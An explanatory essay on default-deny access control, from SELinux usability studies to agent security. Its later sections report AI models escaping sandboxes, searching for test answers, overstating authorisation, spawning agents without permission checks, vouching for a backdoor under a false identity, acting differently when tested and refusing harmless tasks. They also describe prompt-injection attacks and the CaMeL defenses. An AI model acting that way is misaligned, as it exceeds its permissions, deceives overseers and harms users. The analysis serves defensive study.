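The rules are hard to understand as a whole. *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026) describes a simplified default policy of nearly 40,000 lines, and points out that someone who understands each line may still be unable to tell what the lines do together.

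### Four ways to fix a web page

Suppose that an administrator writes a web page in her home directory and moves it to the web server's folder. A file that moves within a disk normally keeps its label, so SELinux still treats the page as a private file and refuses to let the web server read it. Visitors get an error message. The administrator checks the ordinary permissions, which are correct. She could then do any of the following:

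| Response | Does the page work? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Give the page the right label | yes | nothing |
| Generate a rule from the logged refusal | yes | the web server may read other files with the private label |
| Make SELinux permissive for the web server only | yes | SELinux no longer restricts the web server |
| Make SELinux permissive everywhere, or disable it | yes | SELinux no longer restricts any program |

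All four fixes stop the complaints. The best one requires her to know that labels exist and that this one is wrong, whereas making the whole system permissive takes one short command and no diagnosis. That command also works for almost any SELinux problem, so an administrator who has learned it has little reason to learn other fixes.

Generating rules from the log can amount to approving everything, though it seems more careful. The usual tool, audit2allow, turns logged refusals into rules that permit the same actions, including any that an intruder attempted. Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off* complains that administrators can't tell what the generated rules do, and that a system update may conflict with them months later, when nobody remembers where they came from. The log can also be incomplete. Red Hat's troubleshooting guide, *Fixing Problems*, has a section on refusals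 that SELinux doesn't log.

Other software also gives administrators too little information about why it refused access. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, examined five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, between 14% and 65% of the places in the code that refuse access wrote nothing to the log by default. They built a tool that adds the missing details, such as who asked for what, and gave 32 administrators six real problems to solve. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages.

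In a similar test of *Multiview*, the tool that suggests narrow fixes, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2% among 20 participants. The same research group designed and tested both tools, and people may take more care in a study than at work. But the improvements are so large that administrators probably make many overly broad fixes because they don't know what caused the problem. Online advice can make matters worse. For one problem with the Apache web server, the most popular answer on a forum was to turn off Apache's access control entirely.

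Turning SELinux back on is harder than turning it off. Datadog's *Ensure SELinux is Not Disabled* warns that new files don't get labels while SELinux is disabled. In the mailing-list discussion *SELinux smolt stats*, Kreuter (2008) noted that turning it back on then requires a scan of the whole disk, which some people never get round to. An administrator who meant to disable SELinux briefly may therefore leave it off for years.

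### How often do people disable SELinux?

Nobody seems to have reliably measured how often administrators switch the controls off. The closest thing to a measurement is an opt-in survey of computers running Fedora, a version of Linux that turns SELinux on by default. In February 2008, *SELinux smolt stats* (Morris, 2008) reported that SELinux was enabled on only 46.7% of the 347,347 computers surveyed. But the survey began collecting SELinux data only with Fedora 8, the newest version, and Walsh (2008) explained that computers without that data were counted as having SELinux disabled. Morris found SELinux enabled on 94% of Fedora 8 computers.

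The higher figure is misleading too. Morris confirmed that it includes computers in permissive mode, and Fedora 8 was only about three months old, so many owners had not had long to run into problems. Nemoy (2008) estimated that the survey covered about 10% of Fedora use. In *SELinux removed from desktop cd spin?*, another user told Farris that the survey also missed most automated installations.

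By July 2010 the survey's figure for SELinux use was 68.9%, according to Sundaram (2010) in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*. He was replying to a developer who knew nobody who enabled SELinux. The figure and the developer's experience could both be accurate, since developers change their systems more than most people do, so SELinux blocks them more often and gives them more reason to turn it off.

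In the discussion *selinux on/off percentage*, Peltier (2012) wrote that he enforced SELinux on almost all his servers but on none of his desktops, because it was too hard to manage for research work. Hoffman (2012) tried it on web servers and ended up disabling it.

### An experiment with three systems

*Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) tested whether people could restrict programs themselves, comparing SELinux with two alternatives. AppArmor identifies files by name instead of by label. Its user runs a program, then reviews a list of its actions and allows or denies each one. With FBAC-LSM, which one of the researchers had created, the user specifies what kind of program it is, such as a web browser or a game, and the system supplies detailed rules to match.

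The participants were mainly information technology students and members of Linux and security groups. Of the 46 who started, 39 finished. Each used all three systems, in random order, to restrict the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had modified to behave like malware. The results for the browser were:

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created a policy and enforced it | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
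| Did so, and the browser still ran | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
| Average usability rating out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |

The totals differ because some of the virtual machines stopped working. Seven froze at startup, apparently because of SELinux rules the participants made. Other participants wrote an SELinux or AppArmor policy but left it in a mode that only logs violations, probably without realising it.

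The game tested whether people could recognise suspicious behaviour by trying to read the file that holds the computer's scrambled passwords, which no Tetris game needs. On 28 of the 38 AppArmor machines (74%), the game could still read this file at the end. Eleven of the 38 had no enforced policy for the game. If the game could read the file on all 11, then 17 of the 27 enforced policies (63%) also allowed it. The equivalent figure for FBAC-LSM is 2 of 32 (6%). Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, and even security professionals and Linux administrators failed to notice anything wrong.

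SELinux already had rules for the game that conflicted with any new ones, so 22 participants couldn't restrict it. The researchers had missed the conflict themselves, both when they set up the machines and in a pilot study, because the error message was so obscure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SELinux, because experts normally write its policies and the participants had about an hour to learn it. The researchers also had a stake in the success of FBAC-LSM, though they didn't tell participants who had made it. Ready-made rules also have a drawback. A mistake in the FBAC-LSM rules for browsers let Opera read another browser's private files on 38 of the 39 machines. But FBAC-LSM's developers could correct it once for everybody, whereas each AppArmor user had made different mistakes.

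### Careless people or badly fitted controls?

Adams and Sasse (1999) challenged the common view among security staff that careless users are to blame for such failures. Their study of passwords, *Users Are Not the Enemy*, drew on 139 questionnaires, about half from one technology company, and interviews with 30 people at that company and a construction firm.

Half of the questionnaire respondents admitted writing passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Many blamed rules that made them remember several passwords or change them often. One employee wrote passwords down because they had to choose a new one every month. Others used a series such as name1, name2 and name3. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for group work, so its staff wanted to share them. Staff at the construction firm could see that security was poor and the threats were real, and they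 took good care of their own passwords.

Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security departments see people breaking the rules and make the rules stricter, which makes them harder to follow. But some of their evidence supports the older view. One man used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that those colleagues would get the blame if anything went wrong.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposed that people will put only a limited amount of effort into security, and comply less once they reach that limit. For example, if an employee will tolerate 20 minutes of security tasks a day and already spends 18, a new five-minute control exceeds the limit, and the employee may save time by skipping an older and more important task. An organisation that judges each control separately would overlook this effect. The idea is plausible but of limited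 use for planning, because nobody can measure the limit in advance. *Comply or die is dead*, which drew on interviews with 126 employees, also identified conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules.

In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues studied hospital systems that make nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. They identified 15 kinds of workaround, such as keeping spare copies of patients' barcodes away from the bedside, and 31 causes, including damaged wristbands, failing batteries and emergencies. Koppel and others later described hospital staff who put polystyrene cups over sensors so that computers wouldn't log them out when they stepped away. The nurses were trying to treat patients, but scanning a spare barcode doesn't confirm that the right patient is getting the medicine.

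Interviews can't show how much of the blame belongs to the control, because people who break a rule have a reason to criticise it. Experiments that test different controls on the same people give better evidence. In the study by Schreuders and colleagues, every participant used all three systems, so differences in how careful the participants were can't explain why 10% succeeded with one system and 87% with another. Carelessness still matters, since nobody forced the participants to click "Allow" without reading. But designers can expect some people to do this, and can show them fewer prompts.

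In *The User is Not the Enemy*, Shirley and Evans (2008) suggested inferring permission from what people already do. For example, if someone opens a file through a program's menu, the program gets access to that file. Shirley and Evans tested simple rules of this kind against logs of real programs and found they could prevent much of the damage from malware without interfering with most harmless software.

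### SELinux on Android phones

Android phones use SELinux too, though most owners have never heard of it. Google introduced it in permissive mode in 2013 and enforced it throughout the system from Android 5.0 (2014). *The Little Phone That Could Ch-Ch-Chroot* (Whitter-Jones, 2019) notes that Android doesn't allow anyone to remove SELinux.

Android differs from a Linux server mainly in who writes the policy and for how many machines. Google supplies the basic rules and the phone's maker adds its own, so a few engineers can write a policy for millions of nearly identical phones. Installed apps run under standard rules for apps, and the owner doesn't have to label anything.

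Servers vary much more. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026) cites a guideline from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, which concluded after a survey of test subjects that applying SELinux to a web server takes a great deal of work. A ready-made policy helps, but it is written for a standard set-up, and an administrator with a different set-up has to understand the enormous policy to adapt it.

Android also changed the incentives for developers. In the 2010 Fedora discussion, the developer who knew nobody using SELinux called the situation a catch-22. Developers disabled SELinux because it broke their programs, and the programs broke because developers hadn't tested them with SELinux. On Android, an app that violates the policy fails on customers' phones, so its developer has to fix it.

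It is hard to tell how much of Android's success comes from a well-fitted policy and how much from preventing owners from switching it off. That restriction alone would probably not have been enough, since customers would have returned phones that kept blocking their apps. The restriction also makes it hard for owners to change the policy, even for good reasons.

Phone makers are now tempted to loosen the rules too. Google's policy includes "neverallow" rules, which forbid makers from adding certain permissions. One respondent to a survey for *SELint* (2016), a tool for checking Android policies, said these rules were sometimes too strict for makers' additions.

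Some organisations have had good experiences with centrally managed allowlists on ordinary computers. In the 2017 mailing-list discussion where Colby College described its failed deployment, Erik Evans of Bowling Green State University reported that his university had begun using Microsoft's AppLocker about three years earlier in areas that handled sensitive information. Those areas had no malware, so the university extended AppLocker to all the computers it managed. Exceptions were common at first but became very rare. Brian Grilli of Penn State was testing AppLocker on fewer than 100 staff computers. He found the rules easy to write because the computers had the same software and staff couldn't install more, but he said he might abandon AppLocker if it became too much to manage.

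These accounts are anecdotal. Evans had no comparison group and could count only the malware that somebody noticed. But at both universities, as with Android, a central office controlled the software and wrote the rules.

### Who may change the policy?

On many systems, an administrator can switch SELinux to permissive mode or, as Datadog warns, disable it with one setting that takes effect at the next restart. Linux Magazine's *Mandatory Access Control with AppArmor* says that mandatory rules apply even to users with full administrator powers, but this is true only while the rules are in force. An intruder who obtains those powers can also switch the rules off, so even a policy with good rules depends on the security of the accounts that can change it.

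One remedy is separation of duties, under which one person proposes a change and another has to approve it. Suppose an administrator proposes 100 changes a year, 10 of which are too broad. If the reviewer catches 80% of those, two get through. If the reviewer is too busy to look closely and catches only 20%, eight get through, and all the legitimate changes still have to wait for approval. The reviewer also has an incentive to refuse too much, because the administrator, not the reviewer, hears the complaints. The delays give people another reason to work around the control.

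A rule that two people must agree to switch off a control does little if either can still do it alone, so the computer has to enforce the rule. SELinux has a setting that blocks changes to its policy and enforcement mode until the computer restarts. Windows accepts a replacement for a digitally signed App Control policy only if an approved key has signed the new one. If the organisation keeps that key on a separate machine and requires two people to use it, an intruder with administrator rights on one computer can't simply substitute a looser policy. Android phones check the maker's digital signature on the system software when they start. On many models the owner can turn this check off, but this erases the phone's data, which discourages owners from doing it casually and protects the data from a thief.

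Locking a policy moves the weak point to whatever can still change it, such as the signing key or the server that distributes policies. It also makes mistakes harder to repair. If the rules that froze seven machines in the usability study had been locked on a company's servers, the staff would have needed a way to restore the old policy without using the frozen system. An organisation therefore needs a tested recovery procedure, as well as an emergency override for urgent work.

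SELinux can also limit the damage by letting an administrator make one program permissive while it continues to restrict the others. If this were as easy as making the whole system permissive, an administrator under pressure to fix a web page would have less reason to remove the protection from everything else. The computer could also alert a second person whenever someone made the whole system permissive, and turn the protection back on after an hour unless both people agreed to leave it off.

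## What carries over to constraining AI, and what does not

Like the administrator of the office firewall, whoever sets up an AI agent has to list either what the agent may do or what it may not do. Much of the evidence for listing what is allowed comes from defending against malware authors, so how well it applies to AI agents depends on how closely they resemble malware.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

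Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, argued that blocklists would fail against an AI that pursues a goal. If its designers forbid one route to the goal, the AI will take the closest route they have left open, which he called the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more intelligent, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it considers inventing a new one. After several more penalties, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

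Some invented scores show why this keeps happening. Suppose the AI expects heroin to produce 100 points of happiness, cocaine 98, a new drug 95, the advertising campaign 90 and jokes 40. A penalty of 100 points on heroin leaves cocaine at the top. The AI will choose jokes only after the programmers penalise every plan that scores above 40, including plans nobody has thought of. If they instead allow only jokes and household chores, the AI picks the better of the two, however many other plans it can think of. Yudkowsky therefore wanted AIs to work within approved kinds of strategy.

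He gives three conditions for the problem to arise. The AI must search for ways to reach a goal, the range of possible actions must be too large for anyone to check, and the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition. A designer who forbids a program to play in the centre can check that none of the other eight squares works the same way. Blocklists can therefore be adequate in small, closed settings.

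Malware authors do something similar when they alter a program to escape a new signature. But they often change only how the program looks to a scanner, whereas the imaginary AI changes what it does. Wagner and Soto's attack, which used only permitted system calls, is a closer match because they replaced a step that would have raised an alarm with another that served the same purpose.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that such penalties look doomed. But he expected sensible designers to avoid building an AI that maximises an explicit goal with exceptions, so he read the argument mainly as a reason to choose other designs. Yudkowsky replied that other designs would probably end up maximising something too.

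Christiano was right that developers would take another approach. Today's agents are language models, and nobody gives them a formula for happiness. But they still sometimes find ways around restrictions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes cases in which the company's Claude models escaped a sandbox to finish a task, or searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 real command blocklists for AI agents and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to.

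### CaMeL

Agents also need protection from other people's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to a colleague, and somebody has hidden a line in the notes telling the agent to send them to a stranger as well. A language model reads the request and the notes as one stream of text, so it may obey the hidden line and become a confused deputy. This attack is called prompt injection.

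In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design that applies least authority to the problem. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts what it needs and sends the message.
2. The interpreter runs this program and calls the tools, such as the one that sends email.
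3. When the program needs something from the notes, the quarantined model reads them. This model has no tools, so it can only return text.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later extension, explains that the labels record where the data came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private notes to anyone outside the company.

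The hidden line can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the notes. A parameterised database query gives similar protection by fixing the command before the untrusted text arrives. The hidden line can still corrupt the data, for example by making the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the labels are meant to catch this. The CaMeL paper calls the labels capabilities, but they are attached to data and aren't the tokens that Dennis and Van Horn described.

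*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and prompt injections, with comparable task performance. But in the tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. CaMeL has to write its program before it receives a tool's output, so it does badly unless the format of each tool's output is documented.

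### CaMeL with several agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about the applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Neither the coordinator nor the database agent followed the planted instruction, but the coordinator copied it into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

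The researchers proved that in any system with at least two agents, one of which can read untrusted data, some request will lead an agent to put that data into another agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each message into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data.

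They tested five language models with 949 attacks under each arrangement. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

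No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% for each model. The attacks were a fixed set, and an attacker who studied the system might do better. Untrusted data can still influence which of the steps already in the program the agent takes. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the test provides little evidence about the labels.

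On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

A rough calculation shows when CaMeL is worth using. Suppose an organisation gives one of the strongest models 10,000 tasks, 100 of them contain an attack, and each failed task costs $20. CaMeL would cause about 1,340 more failures, costing $26,800. Without CaMeL, attacks on the two strongest models succeeded 0.75% of the time on average, so fewer than one of the 100 would succeed. CaMeL therefore pays for itself only if a successful attack costs more than about $36,000. But attacks succeed more often when attackers can keep trying. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus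 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. At 5%, the break-even cost falls to about $5,400.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also reports that one model, Fable 5, itself refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised that the test was built around attacks.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. One version used 1.88 times as much text processing as an unprotected agent. Some attacks still worked, including fake cookie banners and tiny changes to an image's pixels. The privileged model had fixed the plan safely in advance, but the plan relied on a description of the screen, and the attacks made that description wrong. Having two models check the screen raised the text processing to 6.57 times but didn't stop the pixel attack.

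### A permitted tool is more like an interpreter than a file

A file hash on an allowlist permits only one file, but an entry that lets an AI agent run commands or visit a website permits whatever the agent can do with that access, which may be a lot.

Anthropic learned this with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, including that of Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to that address, using a key that belonged to the attacker's account. The control let the files through because the address was on the list. Anthropic now treats approving an address as allowing every function available there. It fixed the control by accepting only requests that carry a token issued for the current session.

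Application allowlists have the same weakness, as attackers showed by using scripts and "living off the land" (misusing legitimate programs already on the machine). The remedy is also to replace a general tool with narrow ones, such as one that can only send messages to three named colleagues. This suits an agent that handles invoices much better than a programming agent, which people use precisely because it can run almost any command.

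When a tool runs on someone else's server, its owner can change it after the user has approved it, so approving it is closer to trusting a publisher than to allowlisting a file by its hash.

### The AI is already on the list

Application allowlists stopped most of the malware in the earlier tests from starting because it was not on the list. An AI agent is a program the organisation has approved, so an allowlist would let it run. The high scores of allowlists against malware are therefore almost irrelevant to how well a list would restrain an agent.

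In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested what an approved agent could be led to do by sending an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The instructions looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. As far as Claude could tell, its user had asked for this, and Anthropic observes that a human contractor would have done the same.

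But computer security has long dealt with approved programs that misbehave. Solitaire could read the player's email, and Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file. Sandboxes and least authority, which limit what a program can do while it runs, are the methods that apply to an agent. Anthropic concluded that only such limits could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the connection.

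### The AI searches for alternatives while it works

Malware caught by a blocklist usually stays blocked until its author changes it, but an agent that is refused can try something else seconds later. Anthropic's tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes give some idea of how often this happens. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks and left something outside the sandbox that would help finish them.

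*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the researchers distinguished between reaching outside, using what was there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of unauthorised use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5.

The fall from 25.8% to 1.6% or less shows that a model's behaviour at a weak boundary can improve greatly from one version to another. It doesn't show that the boundary became stronger, since the weaknesses were deliberate. The figures also don't measure the rate in ordinary use, where sandboxes may have fewer weaknesses and give a model less reason to leave, and products have extra safeguards that the researchers turned off.

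The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's general behavioural audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has done little to estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those audits were separate from the sandbox tests, so the 43% can't be used to correct the sandbox figures.

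Human intruders also look for ways around a block. The intruder in the Mandiant case tried several ways around an allowlist and then attacked the server that managed it. An agent is faster and can run in thousands of copies, but it can't get through if every route is closed, so a boundary with few openings is still worth having. An agent's operator, unlike a malware victim, can also tell the agent what to do when it meets a refusal. In the Siren tests, describing the sandbox's rules and telling the model to stop and report a missing permission cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. This helps, but it can't replace the boundary because it depends on the model's cooperation.

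### The AI may find flaws in the software that enforces the list

A default-deny policy is only as reliable as the program that applies it, and AI models have become very good at finding flaws in programs. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. An unnamed security company reported that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

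Defenders can use the same models, with the advantage that they can search for flaws before they deploy the agent and repair what they find. Mozilla has been using successive Claude models to look for flaws in Firefox, and one of its engineers says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. Searching and repairing works less well for an organisation that installs patches slowly. A new model may also find flaws that every older model missed, so the riskiest time is when it first runs inside software that only older models have checked.

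The choice of software also matters. In Anthropic's experience, widely used sandboxing components held up, while the parts it wrote itself failed, including the control that checked Cowork's internet addresses. A small kernel with a machine-checked proof, such as seL4, leaves even fewer flaws for a capable model to find, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

### The AI can persuade, or act for, whoever maintains the list

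Malware usually can't argue with an administrator, but an AI agent can explain why it needs a permission, and its explanation may be wrong or dishonest. Many people don't need much persuading. Claude Code at first asked users to approve each command that might change something, and they approved about 93% of requests. Most of these were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones users let through, but Anthropic found that users became less attentive as they received more requests.

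The most troubling case is a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes one run in which the model spent 34 hours trying to get a backdoor into a public software project. When somebody challenged the change, the model used a false identity to vouch for itself.

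This shows that a model can try to deceive the people who decide what to approve. The model didn't defeat default-deny, because the institute had deliberately opened the connection to the internet, which it has since stopped doing as standard practice. A default-deny network would have blocked the whole attempt, whatever the model was trying to do.

Agents can also get around controls in the course of ordinary work. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model got around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised, or started further agents with their permission checks turned off. In all of these cases, the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, which could still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs.

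The best protection is to keep the policy where the agent can't change it. Signed policies and a second approver help, as they do with human administrators, as long as the agent never holds the signing key. The approver should check the request against an independent source, such as the original task, because an agent that writes both the request and its supporting evidence can mislead two people as easily as one.

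### "Harmless" has no hash

A computer can get a definite answer by comparing a file's hash with a list, but it can't do this with "harmless action", because the same action may be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. Deleting a folder is routine if it holds temporary files but not if it holds the only copy of the accounts. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about "poisonous", which is a single word to a person but covers an extremely complicated range of molecules.

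One option is to have another model review commands before they run, as Claude Code does in its "auto mode". By Anthropic's figures, auto mode catches about 83% of actions that go further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 100 of every 100,000 commands went too far, it would stop about 83 of them and let 17 through. It would also block about 400 harmless commands, so only about one block in six would be justified. These error rates may be acceptable for an agent that can do little damage, but not for one that could delete a company's backups with a single mistake.

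An allowlist for an agent can use conditions that a computer can check, such as whether a recipient is on the staff list, whether a file is in the project folder or whether a payment is below $50. It doesn't have to define harmlessness, just as the postcode rule didn't have to recognise attacks. But these conditions can't cover everything that matters. An email to an approved colleague may contain a false figure, and a program saved in the right folder may contain a serious error, so someone still has to check the work itself.

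### Limiting effects whatever the program intends

Most of these differences matter less if the limits don't depend on why the agent acts. An agent that can only read a database can't delete records, whether an attacker has misled it, it has misunderstood its user, or it has some purpose of its own. If a password never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there. Such limits also avoid Cohen's problem, because nobody has to predict what the agent will do. Limits of this kind are the main reason to expect lessons from computer security to apply to AI.

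Even under a default-deny policy, the permissions an agent needs for its task are often enough to cause harm, so an attack can consist entirely of permitted calls. A payroll agent has to be able to pay people, so it can pay the wrong ones. A limit of $5,000 per payment reduces the damage from one mistake but not from 1,000 smaller ones, unless the total is also limited.

An agent's work can also have effects outside the sandbox. Suppose a programming agent is not allowed to change a company's live website, but engineers install the code it writes there. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent lacks permission to change the website but may have the authority to do so through the engineers. This authority is small if the engineers review the code carefully, but if they approve everything, the sandbox hardly restricts the agent.

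People also keep giving agents more power. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It reasons that better training has made failures less likely, while the possible damage from each one has grown. If the chance of a serious failure falls tenfold and the damage it could do grows twentyfold, the expected loss doubles. Least authority limits the damage only while the organisation is willing to withhold some useful powers.

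### The lessons that survive

The preference for default-deny carries over well to an agent's access to files, networks, money and other programs. The case for it may be even stronger than for ordinary software, because an agent can look for gaps in a blocklist by itself. Default-deny can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, the agent could work there mostly without asking for permission, and permission requests fell by 84%. The preference carries over poorly to what an agent writes or advises, because nobody can list the acceptable sentences in advance.

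Exception creep is likely to be worse with agents. In the earlier model, the stale share of a list was 1/(1 + *rm*), where *r* is the share of entries checked each month and *m* is the number of months for which people need an entry. An employee may need a permission for a year, but an agent may need one for a single day, or about one thirtieth of a month. Even if the administrator checked the entire list every month, the stale share would be

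1 / (1 + 1/30) ≈ 97%

Permissions for agents should expire when the task ends, rather than stay in place until someone reviews them. Cowork's session token is a step in this direction, since Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. Experience doesn't seem to make users stricter about permissions. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt it more often.

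A policy can fail because an outsider controls part of it, and this weakness carries over to AI almost unchanged. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in what Claude Code did before its user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a stranger who wrote the project could include a command that ran before the question appeared. Anthropic fixed this by making the program ask before reading the settings. The flaw didn't depend on an AI finding a gap or persuading anyone, because the program had accepted part of its policy from a stranger.
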